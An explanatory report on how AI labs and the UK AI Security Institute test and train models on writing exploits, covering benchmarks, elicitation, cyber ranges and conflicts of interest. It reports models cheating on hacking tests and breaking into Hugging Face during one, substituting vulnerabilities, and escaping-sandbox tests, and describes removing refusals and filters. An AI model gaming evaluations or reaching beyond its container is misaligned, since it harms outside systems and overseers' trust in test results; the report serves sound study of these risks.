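# Training and Testing AI Models on Hacking While Warning of Cyberattacks

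## Exploits, hacking tests and the charge of contradiction

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test how well those models can break into computers. Some tests score a model on writing working attacks against real software, such as web browsers and the Linux operating system. Some developers also train models on such tasks. Meanwhile, the leading companies warn the public about cyberattacks that use AI. In December 2025, OpenAI said its future models would probably reduce the skill and time needed for certain attacks (Axios, *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills*, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter urging governments and technology companies to act at once (Sabin, *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, 2026).

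A company that tests its models on hacking while warning of cyberattacks appears to contradict itself. Whether it does depends partly on the specific accusation and partly on how the company uses hacking tasks, since it can use the same task to measure a model's hacking ability or to train the model to hack.

### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. In a hypothetical example, a website runs a program that shrinks the photographs its visitors upload. The program reserves memory for a 200-character caption, then copies in the photograph's caption without checking its length, so a longer caption spills into the neighbouring memory. This vulnerability is a zero-day for as long as the program's maintainers do not know about it.

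Anyone who suspects the flaw can upload a photograph with a 10,000-character caption and watch the program crash. This input is a proof of concept, which shows that the vulnerability is real but doesn't give anyone control of the machine. An exploit is input or code that uses the vulnerability to gain something forbidden. Most exploit tests look for arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run code of their choice on the target.

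Taking control of a program is much harder than crashing it, because one particular thing has to go wrong rather than just anything. The attacker has to work out what lies next to the caption in memory and shape the overflowing data so that it overwrites something useful, such as the address of the next instruction the program will run. Modern systems also shuffle memory addresses each time a program starts, so the attacker often needs another trick to make the program reveal where things are.

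*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested how far nine models could get in exploiting 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The models were also given the fix for each vulnerability. Each model had three runs at every vulnerability, with up to 300 turns per run. A turn is one round of thinking plus one action. The table shows the number of vulnerabilities on which two Anthropic models reached each stage. The models are Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, and Claude Mythos Preview, which was not. The sandbox is a walled-off region of memory meant to contain the damage when something in V8 fails.

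| Stage | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The input reaches the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| The input triggers the fault, for example as a crash | 37 | 24 |
| Limited control of memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 12 |
| Access to memory, or knowledge of its layout, beyond the sandbox | 21 | 0 |
| Arbitrary code execution | 18 | 0 |

On the vulnerabilities where Mythos Preview reached the top level, it could read and write memory inside the sandbox by about turn 60 and finished between turns 110 and 200.

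A working exploit is not yet a completed attack. Lee and Brumley's test does not cover building a payload that evades security software and stays on the machine, or making the exploit reliable when the attacker does not know exactly which version the target runs. An attacker who takes over the photo server must then reach the data they want, perhaps customer records on another machine with its own defences. Testers study these later steps on a cyber range, a simulated network where a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack.

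Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. Organisations have long hired testers to attack their own systems, and Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of these V8 flaws.

### One task, three uses

The photo program can serve as a test for a model. A tester puts the program in a sealed container, a small software environment with no connection to the outside, and adds a file containing a random string that visitors to the site can't read. The model gets a command line, a debugger and the program's source code, and passes if it submits the string.

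This design comes from capture the flag (CTF), a staged hacking puzzle that a player solves by retrieving a secret string called the flag. Computer security teachers have long used these puzzles. *AgentLSD* (2026), a study of how AI security agents behave when a task contains deceptive material, says CTFs provide an objective check but are an imperfect model of real security work, because the flags are artificial and the challenges are puzzles. An exploit benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to measure how often a model turns vulnerabilities into working exploits. Many benchmarks now use vulnerabilities from real software.

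*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* explains that the difficulty of a test depends a good deal on how much information the tester provides. If the model gets only the code, it must find the flaw itself, as an attacker hunting for a zero-day would. If it also gets a description of the caption flaw and a photograph that crashes the program, part of the work is already done.

The simplest use of the task is to score a model. The company runs the model 50 times, say, and counts three flags. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it does, so the model learns nothing from the test. Developers, governments and corporate security teams want such figures when they judge whether a model is safe to deploy, but good tests quickly become too easy. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security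 company Armadin, said that by the last quarter of 2025 his company considered the public benchmarks "totally saturated". A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish between them.

A low score can mislead too. Companies train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they add safety filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5 produced working exploits for 120 of 898 vulnerabilities with OpenAI's default filters off. When they left the filters on, the filters blocked every exploit attempt. The result with the filters on therefore doesn't show what the model could do for someone who stole it or found a way around the filters.

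So testers often reduce a model's refusals and turn off its filters during a test to see the most it can do, a practice called elicitation. Elicitation can also involve better tools or prompts, but these don't help every model. When Lee and Brumley added coaching messages during a run, the number of vulnerabilities on which GPT-5.5 reached limited memory control rose from 13 to 22, while the number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Elicitation doesn't add new skills to the model's weights, but it does make the model more willing to carry out attacks, so the container it runs in needs to be secure.

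Unlike testing, training changes the model. The photo task becomes a reinforcement learning (RL) environment when success earns a reward that is used to update the model. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in and around this industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how this works. The model attempts the task, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the training process uses the scores to adjust the weights in favour of whatever worked. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the photo program and two of them reach the flag. Training makes the steps in those two more likely next time, perhaps including the habit of mapping the memory around the caption before writing anything. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing, so several interviewees wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. The purpose of the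 training is to make the model a better attacker, and if it works, the model will be one after thousands of such tasks.

In practice, elicitation can be hard to separate from training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied the worst that a determined adversary could do with gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. In "anti-refusal training", they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% and left its general abilities intact. In "domain-specific capability training", they trained it to solve capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. They describe the whole exercise as eliciting maximum capabilities, but the CTF work was meant to add skill, so it belongs with training even though its purpose was protective. OpenAI did not release the resulting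 weights.

Scores alone do not separate willingness from skill. In a parallel biology experiment by Wallace and colleagues, the model's results rose partly because it refused less and partly because it had become more capable. Scores are similarly ambiguous after permissive fine-tuning, which is extra training that makes a model refuse less security work, whether or not it adds skill. Wallace and colleagues also note that dangerous ability can develop without deliberate training, as a by-product of training for harmless ends such as general science.

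### How a test turns into training

Scoring and RL both need an automatic check that the model really succeeded, which is the most awkward component of each. A tester who has built the photo program, the hidden string and the code that compares the model's answer with that string has built most of a training task. Thinking Machines' *Customizing Benchmarks*, a page of technical documentation, describes software in which benchmarks and RL training use the same kind of environment, so one implementation can serve both. Lee and Brumley observe that developers increasingly use capability benchmarks as sources of reward, and they designed their own so that the same set-up can be used for training and evaluation. Demand is much higher for training. An employee of a company that builds environments told Barber and Denain that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20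 to one.

Some published training runs directly reward successful attacks. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes an agent that learns to gain root (full administrative control) on a Linux machine. Wasted steps and violations of the interface's rules reduce the reward, but by so little that any run that gains root scores higher than any run that does not.

Turning a hacking benchmark into a training reward takes some work. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, trained its MiMo-V2.6 models partly on real vulnerabilities, rewarding them for producing an input that triggers a specified flaw. Such an input is a proof of concept. The reward doesn't require an exploit, though the team calls the skill foundational to exploit development. CyberGym, an existing benchmark, checks such inputs by running them on the program before and after its repair, and accepts those that crash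 only the old version. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that this check is too unreliable for a reward, because an incomplete repair makes it reject correct answers and unrelated changes between the two versions can flip the result. A few errors matter less in a benchmark than in training, where each one pushes the model's weights the wrong way. The team instead compared the type and location of each crash with the original bug report. It also had far more material than a benchmark needs, because Google's bug-hunting service OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

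Rewarding a model for finding the flag can reinforce shortcuts. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) criticizes the practice of training on runs that ended in a correct flag without examining how the model got it. If the model guessed the flag or found it in a leftover file, it learns to do that again.

In OpenAI's gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used some of the company's existing hacking tests as training material. They trained on the high-school, collegiate and uncategorised CTF challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test, because a model's score on challenges it has practised is little evidence of how it would do on new ones.

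Outsiders can rarely see whether a company uses an environment for training, testing or both. Barber and Denain found that even the firms that build and sell environments do not always know how their customers use them. A company that says it "tests" models on attacks may therefore also train them on attacks, and much of the dispute depends on whether it does.

### Three forms of the charge

One accusation is that the companies are hypocritical because they do what they call dangerous. The News International's *OpenAI, Google, 100+ firms warn of AI hacking surge* (2026) came close to making it when it noted that several signatories of the August letter had seen their own AI systems serve as attack tools that summer. The charge holds only if the conduct and the warning concern the same thing. Scoring a model in a sealed container is very different from attacking a hospital. Training a model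 to attack is closer, and the charge would be stronger if there were evidence that a company does so quietly while asking rivals to abstain, or exempts itself from precautions it urges on others. Open disclosure would weaken the charge, as would a consistent public case for the practice. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes such a case, arguing in part that attackers can strip the safeguards from models they control and build their own hacking agents. A company that openly makes this argument and acts on it is not being hypocritical, though it may be badly wrong.

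Another charge is that the companies are making a self-defeating mistake, because the work raises the very risk they warn of. Good faith doesn't answer this charge, since only consequences count. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts OpenAI's report in July 2026 that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a hacking benchmark. According to the National Law Review, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual controls to measure the models' maximum capability. Testing for maximum capability can therefore do harm even without training a model to attack. The charge would be stronger if specially trained models were stolen, or if attackers trained their own models on published benchmarks.

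The charge of contradiction would be weaker if there were evidence that general progress in coding would have produced the hacking skill anyway, or that defenders have gained more from it than attackers. Epoch AI expects that the strongest models up to July 2026 have been mainly good for security, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to them, and points to a large increase in serious vulnerabilities disclosed and patched. That judgement covers a short period, and the number of patched vulnerabilities does not measure how many attacks the patches prevented. The restrictions also help only for a limited time. Outside testers found that GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, was as good at hacking as Anthropic models from only four to seven months earlier.

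The remaining accusation is that the warnings serve self-interest by selling products or winning influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made it against Anthropic in April 2026, when Anthropic was warning about the hacking skill of Claude Mythos and offering the model to a select group of organisations. Altman compared this to telling people that a bomb was about to fall on them and adding "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million", as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). The same month, OpenAI released its own security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted partners only.

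Warnings that went further than the test results would support this charge, as would proposals for rules that only the largest companies could afford to follow. The charge would be weaker if a company gave up substantial revenue to withhold a model, or if testers with no financial stake confirmed the company's claims. Even proof of a commercial motive would not settle whether the warning was true. Early users of the Anthropic and OpenAI models, interviewed for Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026), partly supported both sides. They said the models did not hack in entirely new ways, but worked faster and at greater scale, and increasingly turned vulnerabilities into working exploits.

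## ExploitGym and ExploitBench: why labs score models on writing attacks

In May 2026 university researchers released two exploit benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, that were far harder than the hacking tests AI companies had relied on. Both use real vulnerabilities that the software's maintainers have already fixed, and the model has to produce a working exploit. Anthropic and OpenAI now report results on them when they release new models, and OpenAI uses such results to help decide how much protection a model needs.

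### Why the older tests stopped working

Many of the older tests were collections of CTF puzzles. Cybench, one of the best known, has 40. By spring 2026 the best models had saturated Cybench and most tests like it. According to Particle News, GPT-5 scored 27% on OpenAI's own CTF collection in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its September model, OpenAI retired the collection as saturated, along with CVE-Bench, a test built on 40 vulnerabilities in web applications.

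This caused trouble when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and said its hacking skill was a large step up. *Section 3*, a summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card, says Mythos Preview saturated nearly all the existing benchmarks. Sceptics could point out, as Epoch AI recounts, that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cybersecurity tests, and saturated tests can't settle that argument. Anthropic had to rely on demonstrations in which the model looked for zero-days and wrote exploits for them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure the model.

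Some older benchmarks used real software but counted a crash as success. CyberGym, which has 1,507 real vulnerabilities, is one of them. Lee and Brumley object that this leaves out the hard part. In their ExploitBench results, Mythos Preview would have scored 90% and GPT-5.5 66% if triggering the fault had been enough. For arbitrary code execution under the same conditions, Mythos Preview scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored zero.

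### ExploitGym: 898 chances to take control

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Of these, 520 involve userspace programs (ordinary software such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL). Another 185 involve V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that controls what every other program may do.

For each task the model receives the program's source code, a compiled copy, a description of the vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The flaw is already known, and the model's job is to turn that input into an exploit. The testers normally withhold the maintainers' fix. A second copy of the program runs in a separate container with a flag that the model can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. The model gets one two-hour run, during which it can reset the target and try again.

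To pass a task, a model must capture the flag, and an AI judge must then confirm from the record of the run that the exploit used the vulnerability in the task and didn't get in some other way. Wang and colleagues ran the whole benchmark with the usual defences off, then repeated each model's successful tasks with the defences on. The table shows how many tasks each model succeeded on.

| Model | Intended vulnerability | Any captured flag | Intended vulnerability, defences on |
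|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captured the flag in 226 of the 898 tasks (25.2%). It exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 of them (17.5% of all tasks) and took control through a different vulnerability in the other 69. Models that used a different vulnerability had usually found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one in the task. Less often, they gave up on the given flaw and searched for others.

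A maintainer deciding how urgently to fix a particular bug needs the 17.5% figure. The 25.2% figure seems more relevant to me for judging how dangerous a model is, since an attacker doesn't care which vulnerability works.

The flag count is also biased, because the tasks use old versions of the software and a model may remember other vulnerabilities that researchers have since published. The choice of measure changes the comparison between companies. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% on intended vulnerabilities but by only 8% on flags. In the Linux kernel, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest of the three areas, GPT-5.5 had 22 successes and Mythos Preview had 12.

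Most of the tasks come without a reference exploit, and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, so neither percentage is a share of a known maximum. At least one run succeeded on 239 tasks, counting all the models and some longer runs. Mythos Preview's 157 is about two thirds of that.

The longer runs lasted up to six hours. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Results under the standard limit therefore understate what Mythos Preview can do, and a real attacker would have no reason to stop at two hours.

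The defences, however, made a large difference. They include shuffling memory addresses and, for V8, a sandbox that contains damage. With them on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of 120. These are minimum figures, because Wang and colleagues did not retry tasks that a model had failed with the defences off. The results are also useful to people who build defences, because they suggest that V8's protections were less effective against Mythos Preview than the userspace ones. The model still succeeded on 17 of its 38 V8 tasks, but on only 25 of its 107 userspace tasks.

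### ExploitBench: how far up the ladder

ExploitBench is much smaller, with 41 V8 vulnerabilities, but it records how far a model gets. Unlike in ExploitGym, the model receives the maintainers' fix but no input that triggers the flaw, and V8's defences stay on. Lee and Brumley limit the number of turns instead of hours, so a slow connection to a company's servers doesn't lower the score.

They split the five tiers, which range from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution, into 16 capabilities. Four of these concern memory inside the sandbox and five concern memory beyond it. A model also gets credit in the top tier for redirecting the program without yet running the attacker's own code.

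A program checks each capability, with no AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read a forbidden part of memory, for example, the program puts a random number there and requires the exploit to return it. It repeats the check three times with fresh numbers and a different memory layout, and the exploit has to pass every time. Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, and none earned credit for it.

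Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 of the 41 vulnerabilities when it worked unaided and on 16 when the software sent it coaching messages. Cheng and colleagues combine both sets of runs to report 21 of 41, so the model succeeded on 13 vulnerabilities in both sets and on eight in only one. (The Decoder attributes all 21 to the coached runs.) Chance evidently plays a part, and a single attempt per vulnerability would have missed some of what the model could do.

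On a pass-or-fail test of code execution, all eight publicly available models would have scored zero when working unaided, but the ladder shows how they differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gained limited control of memory on more than a dozen vulnerabilities. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, triggered 16 of the faults but never gained such control, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 triggered only five. These differences matter to a company deciding what to prepare for, because some models regularly stop one step short of escaping the sandbox while others can barely cause a crash.

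The stronger public models could climb the rungs of the ladder inside the sandbox but hardly ever got out of it. GPT-5.5 got out on two vulnerabilities, and in separate runs with OpenAI's own coding tool it reached full code execution on one. Lee and Brumley doubt that more turns would have helped much, because failed runs did not cluster at the 300-turn limit. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a later study of how to draw more exploit skill out of AI agents, reports the share of runs that get past the same sandbox boundary.

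Mythos Preview surprised specialists as well. In one run, it carried out a plan that Lee and another exploit writer had once discussed privately and dismissed as too complex. Defenders could use results like this to decide which bugs to fix first. If a model can turn one bug report into full control and another only into a crash, the first bug is more urgent.

### The scores since May

ExploitBench took less than four months to saturate. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI gives full credit for a vulnerability if any of five attempts reaches code execution, so Astra reached it at least once on each of the 41 vulnerabilities.

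Anthropic's models had also improved. The security company FireCompass cites an Anthropic table in which Claude Mythos 5 scores 78%, Claude Opus 4.8 40% and GPT-5.5 34%. GPT-5.5's score matches the average of 5.51 out of 16 capabilities that The Decoder reported. If all the percentages are averages of that kind, Mythos Preview's 9.90 capabilities would be 62%. OpenAI probably counts more generously, so the gap between 78% and 100% may be smaller than it looks. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

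OpenAI itself doubts that Astra's perfect score accurately measures its ability, because the vulnerabilities are public and Astra may have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended vulnerability, then recalled another known V8 vulnerability and used it to gain code execution. ExploitGym's judge is meant to catch this kind of substitution. ExploitBench's automatic checks confirm that an exploit works, but at the top tier they don't show which vulnerability it used.

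OpenAI therefore built a private version with 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says Astra achieved code execution on these much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the skill was not just memory. Astra also found and used two zero-days during the test, which OpenAI is reporting to the maintainers. Anthropic took a similar precaution with SCONE-bench, its test of stealing simulated funds from smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Cheng and colleagues used 12 cases, all reported after every tested model's training data ended, and Mythos Preview exploited all of them, for a simulated $35 million.

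Astra also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, but OpenAI used a revised version with 869 tasks. In OpenAI's runs, this version limited how much text a model could produce rather than how long it could work, so the results aren't directly comparable with the 157 and 120 from May. It also keeps the model offline throughout. The original allowed some downloads, and in July OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems during an ExploitGym run.

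### What companies do with the scores

OpenAI runs these tests mainly because of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that bases a model's safeguards on the dangerous things it can do. For cybersecurity, the framework has a High and a Critical level. Particle News describes High as the ability to produce working zero-day exploits or to help with stealthy intrusions into companies. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026.

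A model is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended, important real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Astra's results led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level after internal tests and expert assessments. On September 1, OpenAI declared Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level, and initially restricted its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Two days later, it released Astra to the public with safeguards.

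ExploitGym and ExploitBench could not have justified that decision by themselves, because both give the model a known vulnerability and the first Critical condition requires it to find unknown ones. OpenAI's specialists therefore gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting ideas. After 29 hours, it had an exploit that worked on a version without some of the normal protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploit to the official release. In a separate test, it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

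An outside tester reached a more cautious result than OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, but none of the seven hardest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI let Astra use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet, and the two companies may also define "hardened" differently. OpenAI could have relied on Irregular's result to play down its model, but it did not.

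Anthropic's system cards show that it bases a model's safeguards on how its measured hacking skill compares with that of other models. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker at hacking than Mythos 5, so Anthropic gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Claude Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at finding vulnerabilities but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, but lets it do some additional work on vulnerabilities in source code. A company that measured only how well models find flaws, or only whether they cause crashes, would have had no basis for treating these models differently.

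Companies also need to know whether they can contain their own models. OpenAI built a test called Sandbox Bench from 22 targets that resemble software in its internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol into one. OpenAI says it does not depend on these programs alone for protection, and it uses the results to decide which outer layers of security to strengthen.

Labs can reasonably score models on attacks while warning about attacks, because a company can't match safeguards to a danger it has not measured. The weakness in this defense is that OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards good enough. Reaching the highest level delayed Astra by weeks and changed who could use its hacking skill, but did not stop the release. How much the testing protects the public therefore depends on whether those safeguards work.

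### Why testers turn the safeguards off

OpenAI's default filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts on ExploitGym. In 88.2% of cases, they did so before the model had used any tools. In the rest, the model completed an average of 4.4 requests and was still exploring when the filters stopped it.

The resulting score of zero measures only how well the filters block someone who openly asks for an exploit using the benchmark's standard instructions. A company that treated the score as a measure of the model's skill would conclude that the model needed no filters and remove them, even though the filters alone had produced the zero.

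The same gap appears between Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. According to FireCompass, Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, while Fable 5 made 0% progress on offensive work.

Running hacking tests without the released product's safeguards is standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The access programmes that Wang and colleagues used switch off the filters but do not remove the refusals a model learned in training, and GPT-5.4 still refused 36 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 often decided early that a vulnerability could not be exploited and gave up, which helps explain why it did worse than the older Opus 4.6. OpenAI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on what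 a model can do.

Tests of a model's ability to write attacks can't replace tests of its safeguards, or vice versa. The safeguards need to be tested with all of them switched on and people trying to get around them. OpenAI reports that Astra itself refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Company staff among the authors

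Seven of ExploitGym's 16 authors work for companies whose models it tests: three at Google, two at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. According to a note in the paper, the academic authors designed the benchmark and the experiments, while the companies gave feedback, arranged access to models and helped with some runs. Anthropic ran the trials of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Two of its employees, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, co-wrote both the ExploitGym paper and Anthropic's report on how well Mythos Preview did on the benchmark.

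There are good reasons for the companies to be involved. Outsiders could not have tested Mythos Preview without Anthropic's permission, and few academics know as much about getting the best out of a model as the people who built it. The tests are also expensive, with one pass of GPT-5.5 through all 898 tasks coming to about $31,000 at the average costs Wang and colleagues report.

Still, two details of the testing may have favoured Anthropic's model, Mythos Preview. It received a file of instructions that the other models did not get, although Cheng and colleagues say every model had identical prompts. For most models, two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, decided whether an exploit had used the intended vulnerability, and humans settled disagreements. But in the trials that Anthropic ran, its own model Claude was the only judge.

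The judge probably had little effect. When human experts checked a sample of runs, they found that Claude had wrongly accepted two of the 28 runs that used an unrelated vulnerability, while OpenAI's judge had made no mistakes. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be errors, which would still leave it well ahead of GPT-5.5's 120. The sample is small, so the true number could be higher. Counting captured flags requires no judge, and by that count Mythos Preview leads by only 226 to 210. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the extra instructions contributed.

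ExploitBench offers a partial check. Its two authors, Lee and Brumley, are at Carnegie Mellon University, and Brumley also works for the security company Bugcrowd. Anthropic also ran the Claude models for this test, but it gave Lee and Brumley the full records, which they verified, and an automatic grader decided the scores. Mythos Preview had a larger lead on this test than on ExploitGym. Lee and Brumley have published their code and the records for the public models, but not the records for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can't examine the runs of the model that prompted the warnings as closely as those of the weaker models.

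## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks: measuring from outside the lab

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after their release. It has tracked their hacking skill since 2023 and doesn't sell models. Its hardest tests take place on simulated networks, called cyber ranges. If AISI can measure how dangerous models are this way, developers don't need to train them to attack just to find out.

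### From questions to networks

AISI began by testing models in a chat. In one common method it describes, testers ask a model hundreds of questions and a program marks the answers. This is quick, but a model that can explain how to steal a password may not be able to steal one. AISI next used capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, ranging from non-expert to expert level. No model could complete the expert puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

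Even an expert-level capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge tests one skill at a time, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) also criticised CTFs for poorly representing defenders' monitoring. AISI therefore started building its own simulated networks.

One of them, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The model starts with access to the network but, as The Decoder explains, no login details. It must find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and use them to move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. AISI divides this into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

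In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished in six of 10 attempts.

With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. It includes operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed it and got stuck in the office part of the network. The newer version completed it in three of 10 attempts. Anthropic had not announced a new model in between, so a government that tests a model only at launch can miss a later change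 in the model's abilities.

These results partly support Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. AISI, an outside tester with no model to sell, found that it outperformed every earlier model. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close, finishing The Last Ones in two of 10 attempts according to The Decoder and in three of 10 according to AISI's later report.

AISI also estimates how long a hacking task a model can handle. It labels each task in a set of narrower tests with the time a human expert would need, then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

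It is hard to know how far they beat them, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI had no tasks long enough to show where the model would start to fail. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take.

### What a range adds to an exploit test

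In ExploitGym, a model only has to take over one program. On a range, it also has to choose where to look, recognize when a route is hopeless, and decide what to do with each machine it captures, so a model that writes excellent exploits could still fail to find its way through the network.

A range can also reveal dangerous models that are poor at writing exploits. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. An exploit benchmark gives no credit for finding a password left in a file, but on a range that password may give the model access to the rest of the network.

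But the two early ranges were easy targets. AISI had built in a chain of weaknesses that led to the goal. The networks had no defenders or defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded from the April result that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

Cheating also makes the scores harder to interpret. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A real attacker can use any shortcut that works on a real network, but a shortcut that exists only because of how the testers built the simulation wouldn't help against a company. Testers therefore have to read the record of a run as well as count the successes.

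### Zero Energy

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. It imitates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

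This time AISI did not plant a route to the goal. It followed many standard defensive practices, and the network had automated security controls. The models had no internet access. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the tests, so the results do not describe the public products.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
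|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test is a different task from passing it. The comparison does not show how long a human attacker would have taken.

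Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen this behaviour on its ranges before, and it had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

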